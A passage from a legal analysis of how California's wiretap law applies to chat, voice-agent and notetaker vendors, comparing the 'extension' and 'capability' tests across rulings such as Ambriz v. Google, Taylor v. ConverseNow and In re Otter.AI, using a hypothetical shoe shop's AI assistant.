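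| Salesforce, website chat | Garcia v. Build.com, March 2024 | Yockey v. Salesforce, August 2024 |

The Northern District of California issued the ActiveProspect rulings two weeks apart. In *Williams v. What If Holdings*, Loretta Williams complained that ActiveProspect's TrustedForm had recorded her keystrokes and clicks on another company's website. Judge William Alsup dismissed her claim because she had alleged no facts suggesting that ActiveProspect used the data itself. Judge Breyer knew of that ruling when he decided *Javier* but declined to follow it.

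Judge Beeler had meanwhile applied her reasoning in Graham to two more session replay cases. One of them, the Northern District of California's *Yale v. Clicktale* (2021), concerned software that recorded visits to Gap's clothing websites. According to *Ninth Circuit Affirms That CIPA Only Applies To Third Party Eavesdropping*, the trial court in the Papa John's case also treated FullStory's software as a tool. The Ninth Circuit later affirmed on a different ground.

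Some judges had doubted the tape recorder comparison well before Javier. In Saleh, a federal court in Los Angeles held that FullStory did not become a party to Nike's communications merely by providing recording and transmission services. In a suit against the clothing company Lululemon, another judge there let a claim proceed because the vendor, Quantum Metric, allegedly did more than a tape recorder by capturing, storing and interpreting visitors' data. Almost any AI model would also do more than a tape recorder by that standard, since deployers pay for it to interpret data.

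Website chat cases raise the same problem with typed messages instead of clicks. The plaintiff in *Garcia v. Build.com* (S.D. Cal. 2024) had used a chat window on the home improvement retailer's website in November 2022. She alleged that the software sent chats to servers Salesforce owned and controlled, which gave Salesforce the capability to "secretly intercept" them in real time. The court had dismissed her earlier complaint partly because she had not alleged that a third party "intercepted and used the data" for its own purposes. According to FBT Gibbons' *ChatBot or Not*, whose author worked on the case for Build.com, the court dismissed the new complaint too, calling her allegations about the chat function conclusory.

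Jones v. Peloton came out differently because the plaintiffs alleged actual use of the messages. The exercise company Peloton ran its website chat on software from the vendor Drift. Code on Peloton's page allegedly sent each message directly to Drift, although customers believed they were talking only to a Peloton representative. Drift allegedly used the conversations to improve its own software, including the machine learning behind its chatbots. The plaintiffs sued only Peloton, for aiding Drift.

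Peloton argued that improving a chatbot is not like selling data or combining it with other companies' data. It also said that Jones seemed to have used an older, rule-based chatbot, not the AI version. Jones replied that Drift used all the chats to improve its products, whichever chatbot handled them. Judge Lorenz accepted the allegations as true, as he had to at that stage, and denied the motion to dismiss. A vendor that used conversations to improve its own product was not acting solely for Peloton's benefit.

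The ruling did not establish that Drift had done any of this, but it matters for AI providers. They often do not sell conversations to advertisers, which Facebook was accused of doing, and could argue that they resemble FullStory. But after Peloton, a plaintiff can meet the stricter of the two tests by alleging that the provider trained its own models on the chats. FBT Gibbons, surveying the cases from the defense side, also thought many of these claims depend on specific facts suggesting that the vendor benefits from the data.

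The Ninth Circuit's best-known decision in this area does not settle the disagreement. It held in 2020 that Facebook was not, as a matter of law, a party to users' communications with other websites. Facebook could use the data and allegedly did, so both tests give that result. Trial judges still disagreed in 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Same CIPA Uncertainty* asks when the appellate courts will weigh in. The National Law Review reports that one judge that year applied the capability test to OpenX, an advertising technology company that had called itself an extension of the websites it served.

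### Whether every hosted service is a third party

A vendor that runs software on its own servers can nearly always use the conversations it processes for purposes other than providing the service. Defendants can therefore object that, under the capability test, every hosted service is a third party and only software that a deployer runs on its own machines is protected.

The Northern District of California's *Yockey v. Salesforce* (2023) is the best answer to that objection. Pearl Magpayo discussed her insurance and medical information in a chat window on the website of Kaiser Permanente, a health care company. The chat ran on Salesforce's servers, which produced live transcripts, and Kaiser's agents could see what she was typing before she sent it. The judge followed *Javier* in treating a vendor's intentions as irrelevant and applied the capability test. But he dismissed the section 631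 claim because these facts did not support an inference that Salesforce could use the chats for anything except supplying them to Kaiser. Magpayo's section 632 claim survived because a conversation with a health care provider may well be confidential.

Hosting a chat is not enough by itself to make a provider a third party. But the plaintiffs in *Yockey v. Salesforce* (N.D. Cal. 2024) then amended their complaint to allege that Salesforce sent chats to its Einstein data platform and trained AI models on them. They also alleged that Salesforce could use the chats to improve its products, develop new ones, and analyze the conversations for customer service and data analytics. Salesforce disputed this account of its tools but conceded that the plaintiffs had now alleged a capability. The court let the claim go forward.

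The list of possible uses has since become standard. In *Balletto v. American Honda Motor Co.* (N.D. Cal. 2024), the plaintiff at first did not allege that Salesforce had the necessary capability. The amended complaint repeated Yockey's list of three uses word for word. A customer suing the phone-ordering company ConverseNow made a nearly identical list with the company's name changed. The list would be true of almost any company that keeps its customers' conversations in readable form, so the limit that the judge set in 2023 may be little more than a drafting requirement.

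The capability test decides only whether a vendor is a third party. A plaintiff must still prove that the vendor read the message, or tried to, while it was in transit, which the plaintiff in *Gutierrez* could not do. In 2023, Judge Breyer held that ActiveProspect could be a third party, but two of its customers still won *Torres v. Prudential Financial* (2025) for lack of evidence that ActiveProspect read anything in transit.

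### Whether a contract can remove a capability

A provider's contract may forbid it to use conversations for anything except answering them. Whether the provider still meets the capability test depends on whether "capability" means technical ability or permission under the contract. An engineer with the right password can copy the shop's chats into a training set even though the contract forbids it.

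ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) describes a 2025 ruling on Google's software for customer service calls. Google's terms let it use callers' words with the business client's permission, and the court inferred from this that Google had the capability to use them. The ruling gives providers some help, because if a court may treat a conditional permission as evidence of capability, it should treat a flat prohibition as evidence against it.

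The plaintiff has a good reply. The terms in the Google case required a client's permission before Google could use the calls, but that requirement did not protect Google. A customer also cannot see or enforce the contract between a shop and its provider, and the two companies can change it without asking her. Even if Clark had promised her friend never to repeat what she heard, Ribas would still have had an unannounced listener on the line.

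A contract that bars a provider from looking at stored messages should offer some protection if nobody has broken it, but less than a system that stores nothing. Judge Breyer described the test as whether the vendor can use "its record of the interaction" for another purpose. A provider that deletes each message after answering has no such record, but one that stores messages does, even if it promises not to look at them.

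### Proving use before discovery

The extension test has the opposite weakness. A user has to allege what the vendor does with conversations before the user can demand the vendor's documents in discovery. Someone who has seen only a chat window has little basis for that allegation.

In Byars v. Hot Topic, a suit over a clothing retailer's website chat, the court observed that the plaintiff appeared "to know nothing about the role that the third-party vendor plays," in a passage quoted by the National Law Review. She named Salesforce once, as a guess. Williams did more research after Judge Alsup dismissed her complaint and cited ActiveProspect's patent, but the judge still refused to let her amend. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Doubles Down on Dismissal of Wiretapping Claims* (2023) reports that the patent described how the software recorded and retrieved visits but did not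 explain what happened to the recordings afterwards.

Plaintiffs have since found better material in the vendors' own publications. In Thompson v. SoundHound AI, a woman who had telephoned a Chipotle restaurant sued the company whose voice agent answered. Her complaint quotes SoundHound's privacy policy, which describes using conversational data to improve its services and sharing some information with data partners. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that she relies on these statements to argue that SoundHound is a third party under section 631 and not an extension of the restaurant. Federal pleading rules also help plaintiffs, who may plead on information and belief when the defendant alone has the facts, as the court noted in Yockey.

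A user can often satisfy the extension test without inside knowledge, especially against an AI company that publicly says it learns from conversations. But the test favors vendors that publish little. A company with a vague privacy policy may get the case dismissed even if it uses conversations in the same way as a company whose frank policy gives plaintiffs the evidence they need.

The deployer also faces this problem. The shoe shop can read its contract and ask technical questions before it installs an assistant, but it cannot see what happens inside the provider's systems. Under the extension test, the provider could change from a tool into an eavesdropper as soon as it secretly began training on the shop's chats. The capability test at least depends on facts that a careful shop can investigate in advance.

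### Whether a criminal statute calls for the narrower test

Under the rule of lenity, a court resolves genuine ambiguity in a criminal law such as section 631 in the defendant's favor. The Northern District of California held in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025) that the rule applies to CIPA even in a civil suit. The judge used it to read the phrase "in transit" narrowly and did not decide whether the vendor was a third party. He also warned courts against being "so quick to assume" that the Legislature meant to criminalize companies' use of outside software to track activity on their websites, the National Law Review reports.

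A vendor can make the same argument about party status, because the extension test makes fewer people criminals and the rule of lenity therefore favors it. The California Court of Appeal called section 631 "quite ambiguous" in 1979, and federal judges have disagreed for years about whether the same software is a recorder or an eavesdropper. A shop owner has little warning that installing an ordinary chat window may be a crime because of something the software company could do but has not done.

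The plaintiff's answer to the lenity argument begins with Ribas. Justice Kaus, joined by two colleagues, complained in that case that the majority was ignoring "the fact that we are construing a penal statute." He was objecting to the majority's narrow view of an exemption for telephone equipment, not to its treatment of Clark as a listener. The majority kept its broad reading and suggested that people who disliked the law's reach ask the Legislature to change it. A trial judge cannot use lenity to discard that decision, and a strict extension test is hard to reconcile with Clark's liability.

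Lenity is more useful on questions that Ribas left open. The justices in 1985 had no reason to decide when software on another company's servers counts as a second auditor. A court could apply the capability test and still resolve doubts about capability in the defendant's favor by requiring facts that show the provider could realistically use the conversations, rather than accepting a copied list of possibilities. That would stay close to the 2023 ruling in Yockey and leave Clark liable.

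### The shoe shop under both tests

Suppose first that the shoe shop's provider keeps no logs and deletes both the customer's question about the boots and the model's answer once the answer is sent. Under the extension test the provider is a tool, because it has used the question only to answer it for the shop. The capability test probably gives the same result, because the provider has no record that it could use for another purpose. Even the plaintiffs in Yockey, who alleged that Salesforce created live transcripts, failed at first. No rented software could ever be a tool if it were enough, as a customer might argue, that the provider could start logging later.

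Now suppose the provider keeps the logs for 30 days but forbids its staff to open them. The extension test still favors the shop, since FullStory also stored recordings on its own servers and Judge Beeler found it to be only a tool. Under the capability test, the provider would probably count as a third party, because it has a readable record of what the customer wrote and only a promise keeps it from using that record to improve its products. A court that gave the promise weight might still treat the provider as a tool, but the shop could not count on that.

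The shop in the original example is in a harder position under the extension test, because the provider's staff read a small sample of the logs to check for misuse. It is arguable whether those checks serve the shop or the provider, and the judge in Peloton did not settle the point. The judge referred to the "sole benefit" of the party to the conversation, which suggests a mixed purpose could be enough to make the provider a third party. But the plaintiffs in that case had alleged that Drift was improving its own products for profit.

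If the provider trains its models on the chats, it is probably a third party under both tests. It can use the customer's words for its own purposes, and it is doing so to build something it sells to others. A clause in the shop's contract permitting the training would not help the provider, because the customer never agreed to it.

The two tests differ most clearly when the contract permits training but the provider has not yet done any. The provider is already a third party under the capability test, but under the extension test it is a tool until it begins to train, so a customer who asked about boots the day before training began would have no claim on this ground, even though the provider's software handled questions the same way before and after.

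## Rulings on AI phone agents, call analysis and notetakers

Google may use callers' words from its customer service software if the business client agrees. This raises nearly the same problem as a contract that permits training nobody has done yet. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a federal judge held that being able to use the words this way could make Google a third party. Similar rulings followed on ConverseNow's phone ordering, Invoca's call analysis and Otter's notetaker.

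Each ruling decided a provider's motion to dismiss, so none found that a provider had eavesdropped. A case that survives this stage can still fail later for lack of evidence, as Gutierrez did. Anyone who cites these rulings should first check the docket for newer orders.

### Google's call center software

When Misael Ambriz called Verizon's customer service, he first spoke to a "virtual agent," part of a Google product called Cloud Contact Center AI. He alleged that after a Verizon employee took over, Google's software stayed on the line, transcribed the conversation in real time, and suggested replies and articles to the employee. He sued Google under section 631(a).

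Google first won dismissal without a ruling on whether it was a third party. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin relied on section 631(b), the telephone company exemption that had not excused the lineman's report to the police in *Tavernetti*. The exemption protects a telephone company's agents as well as its employees if they act for the purpose of operating the company's services, so a software company can use it when the deployer is a telephone company.

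Ambriz's own case largely established this defense for Google. His lawyer conceded that Verizon is a telephone company. Ambriz alleged that callers took the virtual agent for Verizon's own, which made Google Verizon's representative, and California law defines an agent as a representative. Everything he alleged Google did on the calls helped Verizon serve its customers. He argued the exemption should cover only wiretapping that is "necessary" to the telephone service, but Judge Lin found no such limit in the text.

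This gives Verizon's customers less protection from Google's software than a hardware store's customers have, even if the software does the same thing on both calls. The exemption probably would not have covered Google training its own models on the calls, since that would hardly count as operating Verizon's services. *Tavernetti* also shows that lawful listening does not excuse every later use of what the listener hears.

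Judge Lin doubted that Ambriz could fix his complaint but let him amend it. When she ruled again, on February 10, 2025, the case also covered calls to Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, according to FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws*. Home Depot is not a telephone company, so the exemption could no longer defeat the whole case.

Google compared its product to a tape recorder. According to Goodwin, it also said that it could train its models on calls only with a client's permission, and that the plaintiffs had not alleged it had trained on theirs. Judge Lin applied the capability test and refused to dismiss. She found that Google's terms supported "a plausible inference that Google has the technological capability" to use the calls.

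The word "technological" weakens the position of providers that rely on contractual promises. According to National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025), Google argued that its contracts prohibited it from using the data, and the judge answered that such prohibitions did not change what Google was able to do.

Google also argued that its software had done the listening and that software is not a "person" under section 631. ZwillGen explains that the judge rejected this because Google, a corporation, is legally a person and had acted through its technology. By the same reasoning, an AI provider could not escape liability by attributing the listening to its model.

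Verizon's status as a telephone company had protected Google in 2024, but Ambriz had added a new claim under section 637.5, which provides that anyone who receives subscriber information from a cable or satellite television company may not record conversations inside a subscriber's home without consent. The claim survived because Ambriz had called from home and because other courts had treated Verizon, his cell phone company, as a cable or satellite television company.

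The same judge treated Google as Verizon's agent in 2024 and as a possible third party in 2025. The two rulings are compatible because section 631(b) excuses acts by agents that the section would "otherwise" prohibit, which implies that an agent can be an eavesdropper. Similarly, Joan Clark did not become a party to the conversation by listening on the extension telephone at the request of her friend, who was a party to it.

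### Pizza orders by phone

Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, to order pizza, and an automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's. She sued ConverseNow over the call. Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the suit to proceed in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

Taylor based much of her case on ConverseNow's publications. The company said it processed millions of live conversations a month for more than a thousand stores, and that its "self-learning system evolves even faster every day" as a result. Its privacy policy listed improving its ordering platform, advertisements, products and services among its uses of information. Human agents could also listen in to finish complicated orders and to help the software learn to handle similar ones.

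Judge Illston adopted the capability test, but she relied mostly on ConverseNow's statements about what it already did. She distinguished ConverseNow from FullStory in *Graham* because ConverseNow allegedly used the calls to improve its own product as well as to serve restaurants. She also noted that actual use still matters under the capability test, because a vendor that is able to use conversations can violate the first two clauses of section 631(a) but violates the third only if it then uses what it learned.

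ConverseNow argued that it was a party to the conversation because callers never reached Domino's. The argument is not absurd, since only its software was on the other end of the line, but Judge Illston rejected it because Taylor had called Domino's and thought she was talking to Domino's. Any other answer would let a company become a party to a stranger's call by answering under someone else's name. The shoe shop's provider would face the same problem if it claimed to be a party in its own right, because the customer with the boots thinks she is writing to the shop.

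The judge drew support from *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services*, a 2024 ruling by a federal court in Washington State. A Capital One customer had sued over Amazon Connect, which records and analyzes calls to the bank. Amazon's terms allowed it to use the content to develop and improve its machine learning. The Washington court added that there was "no evidence" that the product was incapable of using the data for another purpose. This reasoning is weak at the pleading stage, when the defendant has had no chance to present evidence, and it comes close to presuming that every vendor can do this.

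Judge Illston did not go that far. In *Cody v. Ring*, another judge had applied the capability test and found the allegations that a chat vendor harvested transcripts to be too general and vague. Judge Illston distinguished that case because Taylor had explained how ConverseNow benefited from the calls.

ConverseNow's last argument under section 631 concerned intent, which Taylor said she did not need to prove. The judge thought she had confused two questions. To establish that a vendor is a third party, a plaintiff only has to show that it could use the conversation, not that it intended to. But the plaintiff must then show that the vendor intercepted the call deliberately. Taylor met that requirement by alleging that ConverseNow had tailored its product to Domino's phone system. Most AI vendors will find it hard to win on this point, because they sell software whose purpose is to process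 conversations.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies either to disable and contractually prohibit the use of recordings for training, or to announce that a third party operates the agent. It warns that some courts may require companies to do both. Disabling the use as well as prohibiting it makes sense after *Ambriz*, because a technical barrier addresses the capability test more directly than a contractual prohibition does.

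### Call analysis for AT&T

Invoca's call analysis software, unlike ConverseNow's and Google's products, never speaks to callers. AT&T customers sued Invoca over their calls to AT&T, and on November 17, 2025, Judge Hernán Vera of the Central District of California let their CIPA claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025).

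Invoca argued that it was only an extension of the company that received the calls. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that Judge Vera adopted the capability test and found the plaintiffs' allegations sufficient, since they had alleged both that Invoca could use the calls for its own purposes and that it did. He also accepted allegations of undisclosed phrase-spotting, AI analysis of the conversation and sentiment detection by a third party as enough to plead eavesdropping. Law360's *Martin Valencia et al v. Invoca, Inc* (2025) notes that the ruling relied on two recent district court decisions.

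AT&T is a telephone company, so Judge Lin's 2024 reasoning suggests a defense for Invoca under section 631(b). Invoca would have to show that it acted as AT&T's agent and listened to the calls in order to operate AT&T's services. The defense might cover a dashboard that shows AT&T why people are calling. It would be much less likely to cover any use of the calls for Invoca's own business, which is what the plaintiffs allege.

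In a related case, Mike Xavier sued the car retailer AutoNation, which used Invoca's software, for letting Invoca listen to calls across its California dealerships. Another judge of the same court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, because Xavier had not sufficiently shown that AutoNation expressly aimed its conduct at California, according to Bloomberg Law's *AutoNation Wins Bid to Dismiss Customer Call AI Wiretap Lawsuit* (2026). Because the ruling was about jurisdiction, it does not help Invoca show that it is only a tool.

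### Otter's notetaker

In a meeting, the person who turns on the notetaker is one of the speakers. Otter therefore argued to Judge Eumi Lee in San Jose that its software works at the direction of the host or account holder and cannot be a third party. The case, *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, combines four class actions from 2025. The lead plaintiff, Justin Brewer, never had an Otter account. O'Connell writes in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that another participant's notetaker recorded a call Brewer was on.

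Judge Lee rejected Otter's argument in August 2026, ten days after the hearing. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversation data and used it for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine learning models. Based on those allegations, they could argue that Otter was an eavesdropper rather than the host's service provider.

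The main wiretap claims survived under both CIPA and the federal statute, as did the claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law over Otter's alleged capture of voiceprints. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but gave the plaintiffs permission to amend. The live claims may therefore change.

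Some of the privacy claims failed because several plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). O'Connell reports that the invasion of privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider, and that calling a conversation "sensitive" was not enough. Section 631 protects ordinary conversations as well as intimate ones, so the claims under it did not depend on this distinction.

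Otter was the defendant, so the judge had no occasion to hold a host liable. O'Connell, a consultant to wealth management firms, reads too much into the ruling by telling them it confirms that consent laws also apply to Otter's customers. A host could face a claim for aiding the vendor, as Bloomingdale's did, but the plaintiff would have to plead and prove it.

### How many rulings depended on the choice of test

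| Ruling | Software | Basis for the ruling | Evidence of the provider's own purposes | Outcome | Likely outcome under the extension test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambriz v. Google, June 2024 | Virtual agent and live assistance for employees | Telephone company exemption | Not considered | Dismissed with permission to amend | Same |
| Ambriz v. Google, February 2025 | The same product | Capability test | Terms allowing use with a client's permission | Claims proceed | Probably dismissed |
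| Taylor v. ConverseNow, August 2025 | Phone ordering agent | Capability test | Website and privacy policy on learning from calls | Claims proceed | Same |
| Valencia v. Invoca, November 2025 | Call analysis | Capability test | Allegations that Invoca can and does use calls | Claims proceed | Same |
| In re Otter.AI, August 2026 | Meeting notetaker | Alleged retention and use for Otter's own purposes | Allegations of training on conversations | Wiretap claims proceed, some others dismissed | Same |

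Four of these rulings reached the third-party question, and three would probably have had the same outcome under the extension test. The plaintiffs in those cases alleged actual use. ZwillGen (2026) observes that the easiest data for an AI company to obtain is the data already flowing through its product.

The choice of test could matter more once a case gets past the pleadings. ConverseNow's privacy policy supports an inference that it learns from phone orders, but the policy's general statement about improving services does not prove that the company used Taylor's call. Under the extension test, she would need evidence from inside the company about what it did with calls like hers. Under the capability test, she might only need to show that ConverseNow kept the recordings in a form it could use.

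*Ambriz* is therefore the most important of the four for a provider that promises not to train. The shoe shop's provider makes that promise, and a judge who followed *Ambriz* would probably focus on the 30 days of readable logs it keeps. The provider's best reply is that its contract forbids training altogether, whereas Google needed only a client's agreement to train. The extension test would give the provider a much better chance of early dismissal, although its staff's checks for misuse could still count against it.

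### Recording claims under section 632

Taylor also sued under section 632, which bans the secret recording of confidential communications, even by a party to them. ConverseNow could therefore be liable even if it showed that it was a party to the call. The extension argument helps a vendor more here, because if the software is only the restaurant's recorder, the vendor can argue that the restaurant made the recording. The restaurant would still need the caller's consent.

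The dispute under section 632 therefore shifts to whether the conversation was confidential. The California Supreme Court held in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002) that a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. ConverseNow argued that there was no confidentiality interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms." Judge Illston called the remark flippant and pointed to the name, address and credit card details that Taylor had also given.

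ConverseNow relied on *Swarts v. Home Depot*, in which a court found no expectation of confidentiality in a chat about home improvement products, exchanges and pending orders. Judge Illston thought Taylor's call was closer to two cases about payment details. In *Bales v. Sierra Trading Post* (2013), a customer gave his credit card information over the phone without being told that anyone was recording. In *Smith v. YETI Coolers* (2024), a payment processor allegedly took customers' financial information and used it in a fraud prevention tool. Judge Illston held that sharing personal and financial information was enough to support an expectation of confidentiality, at least at the pleading stage.

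The result is sensible, but the inference from the sensitivity of the information to the caller's expectations is rather quick. Someone who reads out a card number certainly doesn't want strangers to hear it, but she may know that many businesses record their calls. Under *Flanagan*, the test is whether she expected to be overheard or recorded, and the sensitivity of a card number is only indirect evidence of that. A jury might give more weight to whether she heard a recording notice.

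The distinction between *Swarts* and *Taylor* could divide a single call to the shoe shop. If the customer asks whether she can return boots she has worn once, her question resembles the ones in *Swarts*. If the shop's voice agent then takes her card number to charge her for a larger size, the call begins to resemble Taylor's.

### The complaint against SoundHound

SoundHound's product is similar to ConverseNow's, but the plaintiff in *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* sued in state court. She filed in Alameda County Superior Court in late July 2026, according to *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026). Bleicher and Landis think she left out a federal wiretap claim to keep the case in state court, where the rules on who may sue can be less strict. The case could eventually reach a California appellate court, whose reading of CIPA would carry more weight than another federal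 trial judge's.

She alleges that her call to a Chipotle restaurant went to SoundHound's servers before any human greeted her, and that SoundHound's agent answered, transcribed the conversation in real time and took her name and credit card information. She also alleges that SoundHound kept the information to improve its models and shared call data with outside contractors and processors. If she can prove this, SoundHound will have no stronger claim than ConverseNow to be merely the restaurant's tool, like a tape recorder.

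Unlike Taylor, she acknowledges hearing a notice that the call "will be recorded." She argues that the notice did not tell her an outside AI company would receive the call and use it for its own purposes. That argument is reasonable under section 631, where the complaint is about who was listening. It is less convincing under section 632, because a caller who has just heard the notice can hardly expect not to be recorded.

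Her third CIPA claim avoids that problem, because section 632.7 does not require a confidential conversation. But the section covers only calls between the kinds of phone it lists, and in June 2026 Judge Laurel Beeler, who also decided *Graham*, interpreted that list strictly. She held in *Guerra v. Papa John's* that the section does not require consent to record a call when one side uses internet telephony instead of a landline, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026). If SoundHound's servers receive calls over the internet, the company can make the same argument.

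Loeb & Loeb (2026) write that *Guerra* has "fundamentally shifted the defense landscape" for corporate call centers. The ruling gives AI phone agents a promising defense, since many probably rely on internet telephony. But it concerns only section 632.7 and does not bind the state court that has Thompson's case. Even if that court agrees with Judge Beeler, the section 631 claim remains.

### The complaint against Granola

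In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in the Northern District of California, a Florida woman alleges that Granola advertises its notetaker's invisibility, quoting its website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Saladrigas and colleagues note that she never used Granola or agreed to its terms, but another participant allegedly used it to record her video meetings.

The complaint concedes that customers can send a notice to the meeting chat or display a watermark on their video, but Bleicher and Landis explain that customers have to switch these features on.

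Granola can draw a closer comparison with *Rogers* than most AI companies can. A Granola customer makes a transcript on her own computer, much as Robert Ulrich recorded his own call with a device attached to his own telephone. If the transcript stayed there, it would be hard to call Granola a listener. But Chamberlain alleges that under certain subscription plans Granola uses anonymized meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. The other participants cannot opt out because they have no account. Barnes & Thornburg add that Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that nobody can extract data from a model after training.

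If these allegations are true, Granola would probably be a third party under both tests when a customer leaves the default setting on. If the customer opts out, Granola would be only a tool under the extension test, but a court applying the capability test would ask whether Granola still held the transcript in a form it could use. The class might therefore include people whose claims depend on a setting in someone else's account.

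Chamberlain sues under sections 631 and 632, the federal wiretap statute and several other laws. Barnes & Thornburg consider the federal claim vulnerable because federal law requires only one participant's consent, and the Granola customer gave it. If that claim fails, a plaintiff from Florida would have to rely on California's statutes, which would make it considerably harder to represent people across the country.

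## Whether the provider read the words in transit

To be liable under the second clause of section 631(a), the shoe shop's provider must be a third party and must also have read the contents of a message, or tried to read or learn them, while the message was in transit. Defendants won three cases in 2025 on this second requirement after both sides had gathered evidence. None of the three involved a language model, and an AI provider may find the defense harder to use.

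### From the browser to the model and back

Section 631(a) does not define "in transit." The phrase suggests a single trip between two people, but a question typed to the shop's assistant makes several trips.

| Step | What happens to the question about the boots | Has the shop received it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's browser encrypts the question and sends it in packets | No |
| 2 | The shop's server reassembles and decrypts it | Yes, if delivery to the shop's computer is enough |
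| 3 | The server sends it to the provider with the returns policy | Disputed: the shop has a copy, but nobody there has looked at it |
| 4 | The provider's model processes it and writes a reply | Still disputed, for the same reason |
| 5 | The reply goes to the customer through the shop's server | Almost certainly, since the shop is now answering |
| 6 | The provider's staff read the log a week later | Yes |

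The shop will argue from step 2 that the question has already arrived by the time the provider gets it. The customer can answer that the server only relays her question, as a switchboard relays a call. She can also note that the clause covers a message "passing over any wire, line, or cable," and that her question does so again at step 3.

The shop loses this argument if its chat window sends messages straight to a vendor, as Peloton's allegedly did. The reply is a separate message, and the provider has little need to intercept it because the provider's own model wrote it.

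The order of events is much harder to dispute with live speech. On a call like the one Ambriz made to Verizon, the software transcribes the start of a sentence while the caller is still talking, and Judge Lin let his claim proceed. The California Supreme Court also let a claim go ahead against Joan Clark, who listened on an extension telephone and heard Ribas's words no earlier than his former wife did. That ruling weakens any defense that the employee hears each word a moment before the software recognizes it. It makes more sense to treat the whole call as in transit until it ends than to time each word. Software that starts processing a recording after the caller hangs up would then be too late to violate the second clause.

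### The evidence in Gutierrez and Torres

Nora Gutierrez sent her messages to Converse through a chat window that ran on Salesforce's software. Mayer Brown's *CIPA Claims Stumble at Summary Judgment* (2025) reports evidence that the software encrypted her messages, sent them in separate packets and stored them on Salesforce's servers. Converse kept its chat data behind a password, and its expert said that Salesforce might see the data only if Converse asked for technical help. The messages went to a web address that Salesforce owned, but the trial judge held that this did not prove Salesforce had read them.

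On appeal in *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc* (2025), Gutierrez relied on the encryption and on a spreadsheet that allegedly showed logins from Salesforce accounts. The Ninth Circuit judges replied that, at best, this showed that Salesforce could read the messages, not that it had.

Judge Jay Bybee agreed but wrote separately that he thought the first clause, which forbids tapping telephone wires, did not apply to the internet. A telephone in 1967 had a wire and a single use, whereas Gutierrez had typed into a web browser on an iPhone. The Legislature had amended CIPA to cover cellular and cordless phones but had never updated section 631(a) for the internet, and Bybee wrote that "it is not our job to do it for them." He suspected that plaintiffs prefer CIPA because it pays $5,000 per violation, compared with $750 under California's consumer privacy act. The law firm Blank Rome notes that the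 other two judges did not decide whether the clause applies to the internet.

Judge Bybee's reading of the first clause is convincing, and most federal trial judges in California share it. It is harder to extend to the second clause, which covers "any message, report, or communication" and does not mention telephones. He did not try to extend it, although he thought the legislative history suggested that all of section 631(a) was about telephone conversations.

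Three months earlier, in *Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Judge Breyer had explained in more detail what counts as reading. The plaintiffs had filled in a life insurance form that ran ActiveProspect's TrustedForm, software that captured their clicks, mouse movements and typing as they happened. A few ActiveProspect employees, called "superusers," could open clients' accounts and watch replays of the visits. ActiveProspect argued that its license agreement barred it from using the data for itself. Judge Breyer thought the agreement proved only what the company's policy was, and he left a jury to decide whether the company was a third party.

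The defendants won on the requirement that the provider read the message in transit, so no jury had to decide the other requirement. Judge Breyer held that reading a message takes "some effort at understanding the substantive meaning." TrustedForm had stored a list of undeciphered events, which became readable only when the software later reassembled them into a replay. It had also hashed some entries, such as email addresses, before sending them, but by fixed rules that required no understanding. The superusers could understand a replay, and employees had testified about replays on behalf of clients. The plaintiffs compared these employees to Clark, but no evidence showed that an employee had looked at a visit while it was happening.

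The plaintiffs objected that internet messages travel too fast for anyone to read them on the way, so a strict rule would make the statute useless online. Judge Breyer cited a suit over Gmail as a counterexample. Google had allegedly scanned emails in transit to choose advertisements, and the wiretap claim had survived a motion to dismiss.

### The 0.2-second gap in Eating Recovery Center

In June 2022, a woman diagnosed with anorexia visited the website of Eating Recovery Center, a company that treats eating disorders. The site used the Meta Pixel, the same tracking code that Couture says was on ChatGPT's website. The woman, who sued as Jane Doe, began seeing the company's advertisements on Facebook that day. The company had told visitors that it would "NEVER share or sell" their personal information.

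Judge Chhabria, who had once compared NaviStone to a person listening at a door, ruled for the defendant in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (N.D. Cal. 2025). Both sides agreed that a visitor's browser sent data to Meta about 0.2 seconds after it sent the visitor's action to the website. Meta then had to reassemble the encrypted packets before it could filter out information it did not want to store. The judge held that a message is in transit only until it reaches its intended recipient, and this one had reached the website before Meta filtered the data. He also thought the filtering was more like sorting mail than reading it.

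He admitted that the result was strange, since Meta does essentially the same thing whether it receives the data a second before the website does or a second after. His definition is still very useful to the shoe shop, because the shop's server gets the question first, and the ruling did not depend on anyone at Eating Recovery Center having looked at what its server received. A deployer that uses a vendor's chat window could gain the same defense by routing messages through its own server, even though the vendor would learn just as much about the deployer's customers.

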